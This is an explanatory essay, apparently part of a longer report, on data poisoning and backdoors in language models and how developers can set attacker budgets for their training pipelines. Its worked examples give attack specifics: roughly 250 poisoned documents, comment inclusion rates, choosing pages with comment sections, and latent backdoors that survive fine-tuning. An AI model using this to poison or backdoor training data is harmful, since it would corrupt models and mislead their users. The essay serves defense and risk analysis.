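Some campaigns have visibly affected AI products without reaching the training data. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. An AI search summary can repeat a recent post without any retraining, so this, like the Pravda citations, is evidence about search. Targeting search also gets an attacker quick results, while training may take months and the attacker may never learn whether the poison got in. That could be one reason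 people who want to mislead chatbot users have little need to poison training data.

### The attacks nobody has seen

Neither the Pravda studies nor the reports on Poison Fountain demonstrate a backdoor that entered a deployed language model through its training data. This does not show that such attacks are rare, because the number of known cases also depends on how many are discovered, and a backdoor works best if nobody notices it.

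Suppose ten attackers have each planted a backdoor, and each backdoor has a 5 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If each backdoor instead had a 50 percent chance, that figure would be about 0.1 percent.

Suppose someone starts out thinking that zero attacks and ten attacks are equally likely, then hears of no cases. They should still give ten attacks a probability of 37 percent if discovery is that unlikely, but only 0.1 percent if half of all attacks are discovered. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of discovery. The example shows why a lack of known cases is fairly good evidence against attacks that visibly ruin a model but weak evidence against hidden backdoors.

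Searching for traces of attacks provides better evidence than waiting for reports of them. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners and images since a dataset's release. In a dataset of about 3 million images, they examined every domain hosting more than ten images and found one match, owned by a company that had replaced the old images with advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. But most of its domains hosted at least one changed image, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand, so they might have missed a small attack. Their search also covered only attacks made through domains that had changed owners.

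Practitioners may not know how well they would detect an attack either. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate this from 1 to 100, but the answers clustered around 50 and were too uninformative to use. They also offer a less worrying explanation for the small number of known incidents: few of the companies they surveyed gave outsiders the access an attack requires. That may be true of a bank that trains on its own records, but it applies much less to a developer that trains on the public web.

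The known cases are also a biased sample of attackers. Poison Fountain has a public website, and the Pravda network published millions of articles under domains that anyone can list. Someone who wanted a secret backdoor would have good reason to avoid that kind of attention, so a developer who studied only these campaigns would learn little about how that person works.

Failed poisoning attempts may be easier to find than successful ones. By the HalfLife estimate, an attacker has to post about 25 comments for each one that reaches the training set, so most of the evidence stays on public websites or in the data that curation discards. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots of the same page and flagging comments that appear between them. A developer who searched the flagged comments for unusual repetition would get a rough count of attempts, even without knowing whether any had worked.

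## Choosing and justifying an attacker model for a training pipeline

A developer rarely knows how many people are trying to poison its data, but it still has to decide how much protection to pay for. One common argument is that it should prepare for the strongest attacker, while another is that it should spend the money on the most likely attacks. Both arguments depend on premises that are true only for some kinds of data.

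### The argument for assuming the worst

1. Attackers learn how a defense works and change their poison to get past it.
2. Repairing a poisoned model is expensive, because the developer may have to train it again.
3. A defense that stops the strongest attacker also stops every weaker one.
4. Developers should therefore defend against the strongest attacker.

Attackers can adapt. For example, they have gotten custom-made poison past outlier filters. But the order of events favors the defender because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

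This advantage shrinks when a developer keeps collecting data. NIST describes three real cases. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, so that it would misclassify that family. All of these attackers wrote their poison after the system was in use and relied on later updates to include it. A developer that trains on a new crawl every few months gives web authors a similar chance to respond to its previous model.

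Inspection also works best when the developer knows what to look for. NIST cites a proof that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. For example, a phrase that always comes before German text might be a trigger or the title of a German newspaper column. Testing the finished model is also less reliable when the tester doesn't know the trigger. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, phrases similar to the trigger seldom activated the backdoor, so a tester who guesses a nearly correct phrase may miss it.

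Reading about a filter may help an attacker get more comments through it, but it doesn't help them post more. Adaptation is therefore a good reason to assume that the attacker knows the defense, but a poor reason to assume that they can make more attempts.

How much work it takes to repair a poisoned model depends on where the poison is. Graf and colleagues note that poisoned pretraining data may force a developer to train a model from scratch. If the poison is in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. A few thousand corrective examples may be enough if the developer knows what the unwanted behavior is. NIST also describes "poison forensics", which traces a discovered attack back to the training examples that caused it. None of this helps with a backdoor that nobody discovers, and in that case the developer has to consider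 the harm the backdoor does instead of the work of repair.

A defense with a mathematical guarantee against the strongest attacker also stops all weaker ones, but this isn't true of filters that look for large groups of similar examples. No training method can withstand the strongest conceivable attacker, who replaces the entire dataset, so every defense has to assume a weaker one. The argument that stopping the strongest attacker stops all the others doesn't help in choosing which weaker attacker to assume.

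### The argument for likelier attacks

1. Guarantees become more expensive as the attacker's assumed budget grows.
2. Known attackers are weak.
3. Money that a developer spends on unlikely attacks is not available for likely ones.
4. Developers should therefore concentrate on the likelier attacks.

Guarantees based on voting do require more computation as the attacker's assumed budget grows, since withstanding k changes takes at least 2k + 1 models. But the work needed for some other defenses hardly depends on that budget. Removing every user comment from web pages takes the same work whether attackers posted fifty comments or fifty thousand, and so does checking that nobody has altered a stored file. Developers therefore have reason to be selective about certificates when they assume a larger budget, but not to skip these simpler controls.

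In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case that attackers are weak. They argue that researchers often assume attackers have access to data without justifying that assumption. Developers filter web data heavily and supervise the people who write fine-tuning examples. An attacker who poisons one stage usually has no control over the later ones, so preference training may undo what poisoned fine-tuning examples taught. He and colleagues want researchers to study realistic ways of getting poison into a dataset, and they don't conclude that developers can ignore poisoning.

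Their paper came out before Souly and colleagues showed that the amount of poison needed hardly grows with the size of the dataset. Heavy filtering is less reassuring if an attack succeeds with a few hundred documents. Supervision is also incomplete, because Olmo 3 trained on public conversations with a chatbot.

Attackers can also be weak in one way and strong in another, like those who attacked Gmail with a simple method but sent millions of messages. NIST describes a similar pattern in evasion, where attackers alter the inputs of a finished model. Researchers found 100 deliberately altered examples among 4,600 doubtful cases from a commercial detector of phishing pages. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimization common in research papers. A developer can reasonably expect most attackers to use simple methods, but they may still make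 many attempts. Known cases also exclude undetected backdoors.

Developers have limited money for defenses, and likelihood alone is a poor guide to spending it. For example, companies trying to make a chatbot praise their shoes may be a hundred times more common than criminals trying to plant a backdoor in an agent that makes payments, but the backdoor could still cause more expected harm.

Overall, the evidence supports assuming the worst about what the attacker knows, but making realistic assumptions about what they can reach and how often they can try. The developer still has to decide how much protection is enough.

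### Three decision rules

The table gives invented costs, in millions of dollars, for a developer choosing among three defenses. Each figure is the cost of the defense plus any damage from an attack. A small attack inserts 200 poisoned documents into the training set and does $30 million of damage if it succeeds. A large one inserts 5,000 and does $60 million.

| Defense | No attack | Small attack | Large attack |
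|---|---|---|---|
| Basic filter | 1 | 31 | 61 |
| Source controls, which withstand 500 documents | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Vetted sources only | 15 | 15 | 15 |

If the chance of a small attack is 6 percent and the chance of a large one is 1 percent, three common rules lead to three different defenses.

| Rule | How it chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Lowest average cost: 3.4 for the basic filter, 4.6 for source controls, 15 for vetted sources | Basic filter |
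| Minimax | Lowest cost in the worst case: 61, 64 and 15 | Vetted sources only |
| Stated budget | Cheapest defense that withstands a chosen number of documents, here 500 | Source controls |

Minimizing expected loss makes sense if the probabilities are reliable, but for poisoning they are mostly guesses. The developer may not need precise probabilities, though. Source controls cost $3 million more than the basic filter and save $30 million in a small attack, so they are the better choice if the chance of a small attack is above 10 percent. Judging whether the chance is above 10 percent is easier than defending an estimate of exactly 6 percent.

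Minimax needs no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which attacks the developer lists. Suppose we add an insider who can rewrite any of the data and does $60 million of damage whatever the defense. The worst cases become $61 million, $64 million and $75 million, so a developer using minimax would now choose the basic filter, because no defense reduces the insider's damage and the filter is the cheapest. Taken literally, the advice to plan for the strongest attacker can therefore lead a developer to do as little as possible.

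Requiring protection up to a stated budget doesn't need probabilities either, and a test team can check whether the defense meets the requirement. But this rule doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do or whether the protection is worth its price, so a team following it would still choose source controls if they cost $14 million. It also doesn't guarantee any protection against 501 documents, so its value depends on the evidence for setting the limit at 500.

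A sensible compromise is to design the defense around a stated budget, then use the expected-loss calculation to check that the protection is worth buying. In this example, a developer who chose source controls would have to argue that a small attack is at least 10 percent likely or would do more than $30 million of damage.

### A procedure for setting the budget

1. List every source of training data and write a separate attacker model for each one.
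2. Estimate how many times an attacker could plausibly try to insert poison through that source. Multiply this by the inclusion probability, and add a margin for error.
3. Compare the result with the amount of poison that the harmful behavior requires.
4. Choose a defense that keeps the poison below that amount, or one that limits the harm if it gets through.
5. Give a test team a full description of the defense and have the team try to get past it.
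6. Revise the model when the evidence changes.

Separate attacker models are useful because a web author and a contractor have little in common, but one attacker may use several sources at once. If a backdoor takes 250 documents and an attacker could place 200 through comments and another 200 through a wiki, each source looks safe when assessed alone, but together they give the attacker enough. The developer should therefore add up the budgets for any sources that the same attacker could reach.

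### Web comments as a worked example

Suppose an attacker targets the developer with 260 billion tokens by trying to post comments on randomly chosen pages from a web crawl. At the 0.13 percent inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated, 100,000 attempts would put 130 documents in the training set, and 300,000 would put in 390. The gibberish backdoor worked with 250 documents, so the attack looks harmless at 100,000 attempts but dangerous at 300,000.

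The developer estimates the number of attempts and needs evidence to support that estimate. One source of evidence is a count of near-identical comments in earlier crawls, including those the filters discarded.

One of the two kinds of error the margin has to cover is chance, which makes little difference if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. For 100,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is 130 documents, with a standard deviation of about 11, so 250 successes would be more than ten standard deviations above the expected number. A margin of 40 documents would be ample to cover chance.

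An error in the estimated probability is much more serious, because the same filter screens every comment. If the filter is more lenient than the developer thinks, each of the 100,000 attempts is more likely to succeed, and the error doesn't average out over more attempts. If the true probability is three times the estimate, 100,000 attempts yield 390 documents, as many as 300,000 attempts would at the estimated probability.

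For example, suppose the developer thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the true probability is 0.06 percent and a one-third chance that it is 0.27 percent. The average is still 0.13 percent, and the expected number of documents is still 130. But the actual number will be close to either 60 or 270, and the chance of at least 250 is about 30 percent. A developer who treated 0.13 percent as certain and allowed only for luck would put that chance at practically zero.

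In the study by Graf and colleagues, 7.2 percent of the real comments that survived text extraction passed the filters, compared with 5.5 percent of the planted ones. Using the higher figure raises the inclusion probability to about 0.18 percent, or 176 documents from 100,000 attempts, which gives some idea of how large the error could be. Other developers' filters could differ by more, since the estimate comes from a single pipeline. Tripling the expected number of documents, from 130 to 390, seems a reasonable margin for these errors, though a developer should replace it with measurements of its own pipeline.

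Even that margin doesn't cover an attacker who posts only on pages with comment sections. The probability per post is then about 4 percent, so 100,000 posts would yield around 4,000 documents if websites deleted none of them. The choice of which attacker to plan for matters more than the exact size of the margin, and a real attacker can choose suitable pages.

How much poison an attack needs is also uncertain. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents failed and 250 worked at every model size, so the threshold could be anywhere in between. Short comments may be less effective than full documents, and other behaviors may need more poison. To be cautious, the developer could aim to keep the number of poisoned documents below 100.

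A certificate against 390 documents would take at least 781 models, so lowering the inclusion probability is more practical. Graf and colleagues suggest that text-extraction software could remove user comments or filter them more strictly. If the software missed one comment in a hundred, 4,000 poisoned documents would become 40, or 120 with a threefold margin. Since 120 is slightly above the target, the developer might also follow another of their suggestions and give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account. The developer would also lose honest comments, some of which contain useful discussion.

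The test team should know that the developer strips comments. It would probably look for comments that the software mistakes for part of the main article, or switch to publishing its own pages, which calls for a separate estimate. The team can work on private copies of web pages and use harmless marker phrases, as long as it measures how many of the phrases reach the final dataset. NIST calls for tests with adaptive attackers in its discussion of evasion, but the reasons apply equally to poisoning. If the team fails to get past the defense, that is only limited evidence that the defense works, because a better team might succeed.

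The developer should repeat the calculation whenever it changes a filter, adds a crawl, or new research shows that attacks can succeed with less poison. The developer may also need separate budgets for different languages. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily saturate the web text of a language with little of it.

### Contractors, users, base models and insiders

Other sources need different calculations, because the people behind them know different things and have different kinds of access.

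| Source | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can change | How to count the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted fine-tuning data | The task instructions and some of the quality checks | The examples they write | Examples per person × number of colluders × acceptance rate |
| User feedback | How the current model responds | Prompts and ratings, with new attempts after each update | Accounts × items per account × share used in training |
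| Third-party base model | Everything about how the supplier built it | All of its data and training | No useful count |
| Insiders | The data, filters and tests | Whatever their permissions allow, including deletions | Records one person can change without anyone noticing |

For contractors, the inclusion probability is close to 1. Someone who writes 500 examples and has 90 percent accepted contributes 450, several times the number needed for the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Assuming a small poisoning budget is therefore hard to justify, and the developer has to check both the contractors and their work. Atlantic Council (2025) recommends "know your supplier" practices, which involve checking that everyone in a company's AI supply chain follows good security practices.

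Sampling each contractor's examples separately is much more effective than sampling the whole dataset. If 60 of one person's 500 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 25 from that person has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one poisoned example. A sample of 25 from a dataset of two million would almost certainly include none. The reviewer still has to recognize the poisoned example, which may be difficult if the attacker has made it look ordinary.

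User feedback gives the attacker the most opportunity to adapt, because they can see how the model changed and try again. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with agencies from four countries, recommends that developers protect user feedback as carefully as other training data and validate the model again whenever they add it. Holding feedback for several weeks before training on it would give the developer time to look for coordinated accounts. Limiting each account's influence helps too, but only if new accounts are hard to create.

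The NSA also suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from changes in the data it receives, while abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks. Checking for abrupt changes might have caught the attack on Tay. It is less useful against an attacker who knows the rule and proceeds slowly, or against a backdoor, which leaves performance on ordinary inputs unchanged.

A company that fine-tunes a third-party base model usually can't see the data the model was trained on, so counting documents is pointless. The NSA advises such companies to ask the supplier to certify that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. Because this covers only known problems, a supplier that overlooked a backdoor could sign it honestly. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. NIST describes "latent" backdoors, which researchers designed to survive fine-tuning of a model's last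 few layers on clean data. The company may do better to assume that a backdoor could exist and limit what the model can do, for example by requiring a person to approve payments.

Insiders can add, alter or delete data after curation, so the nasty attacker from learning theory is the closest formal model. NSA recommends storing data in a signed record that allows additions but no silent changes. The developer should verify the record before each training run and stop if the check fails. This exposes unauthorized edits but not harmful changes by someone with permission, so important changes should also need a second person's approval. Insiders may not need to touch the data. NIST describes an attack in which someone manipulates the random choices made during training, which can lower a model's accuracy on chosen classes.

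### What to put in a written justification

Writing the attacker model down lets other people check it, including those who have to decide later whether it is out of date. For each source, the document should contain:

- the harmful behaviors the developer wants to prevent, and the damage each could do
- who can reach the data, and how the developer knows
- the estimated number of attempts and the inclusion probability, with the measurements behind them
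- the margin, and which errors it is supposed to cover
- the amount of poison each behavior requires, and how the experiments differ from the developer's own model
- the chosen defense, its cost, and the results of the adaptive test
- the attackers it does not cover, and who accepted that risk
- the date, and the events that would trigger a review

Recording how the experiments differ matters because people easily drop a finding's conditions when they repeat it. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication about US government contracting, reports that 250 documents can put a backdoor in a language model "of any size". Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and measured one simple behavior before any fine-tuning. A developer with a much larger model may reasonably use the same number, but should say that it is extrapolating.

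The list of attackers not covered is probably the part developers will be most tempted to leave out. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the developer considered insiders and accepted the risk or forgot about them. For the comment example, the developer might write that the budget covers 100,000 automated posts but excludes wiki edits and anyone who can change the crawl archive.

### What official guidance and the law ask for

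Official guidance describes good practices but gives developers little help choosing what attacker budget to assume. OWASP recommends tracking where data came from, vetting vendors, keeping versions of datasets and testing models with simulated attacks. It also recommends using thresholds to detect unusual outputs but doesn't suggest where to set them. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, takes a similar approach. The mitigations that PromptRiskDB reproduces from it include recording the origin of datasets, removing poisoned data and checking digital signatures. A security team could follow all of this advice without deciding whether to prepare for 50 poisoned documents or 50,000.

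NIST's taxonomy describes different kinds of attackers and the weaknesses of many defenses, but it doesn't specify how much data a defense should assume an attacker can poison. It does mention an intrusion-detection system whose designers assumed that less than 2 percent of the data was malicious. Stating an explicit limit like this is useful because it is easy to check against a real data source.

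The NSA guidance comes closest to requiring an attacker model, because it lists threat modeling among the tasks for the design stage. It calls poisoning through expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits "viable threats" for anyone who uses web-scale data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the intended readers, so some of the guidance is hard for a language-model developer to follow. For instance, the guidance recommends against using web-crawled data that an organization can't check properly, and no developer can read 300 million pages to check them.

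For organizations that do use such data, NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources, such as trusting an image caption only if it appears on many websites. This would stop an attacker who controls a few pages, but a network like Pravda, with about 150 websites, could fake agreement by itself, especially on topics that few others write about.

NSA also advises adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. This advice fits poorly with results Souly and colleagues published several months later, in which far more clean data did little to stop a backdoor. It may still work when the added data directly contradicts the poison. NSA does acknowledge that filtering has limits, calling it "a best-effort endeavor" for large models.

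The European Union's AI Act turns some of these recommendations into legal duties. According to Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a Spanish newspaper article, Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data. Article 10 requires developers to verify where the data came from and how it was collected. As Segre describes it, Article 15(5) does not specify how many poisoned examples a system must withstand. No system can resist every possible manipulation, so a developer will have to explain which attacks it prepared for and why it stopped there. A written attacker model would be a natural way to do that once the rules apply.

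It is unclear whether any frontier developer has published an attacker model for its own training data. Anthropic researchers helped write the study by Souly and colleagues, which assumes an attacker who can change a fixed number of examples in any way and wants the backdoor to stay hidden. They chose this assumption for an experiment, and it doesn't describe who could reach Anthropic's data. Graf and colleagues come closer by specifying an attacker's access and measuring what gets through the published Olmo 3 filters, but they did this as researchers studying an open pipeline and covered only comments and advertisements.

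Large developers typically do not disclose their training datasets, as He and colleagues note, and an outsider who doesn't know the sources can't judge whether the assumed attacker is realistic. Developers that keep the details of their filters private could still publish the budget for each type of source and the results of adaptive tests. Similarly, the NSA says model providers should ideally describe their filtering methods and supply evidence that the methods work.
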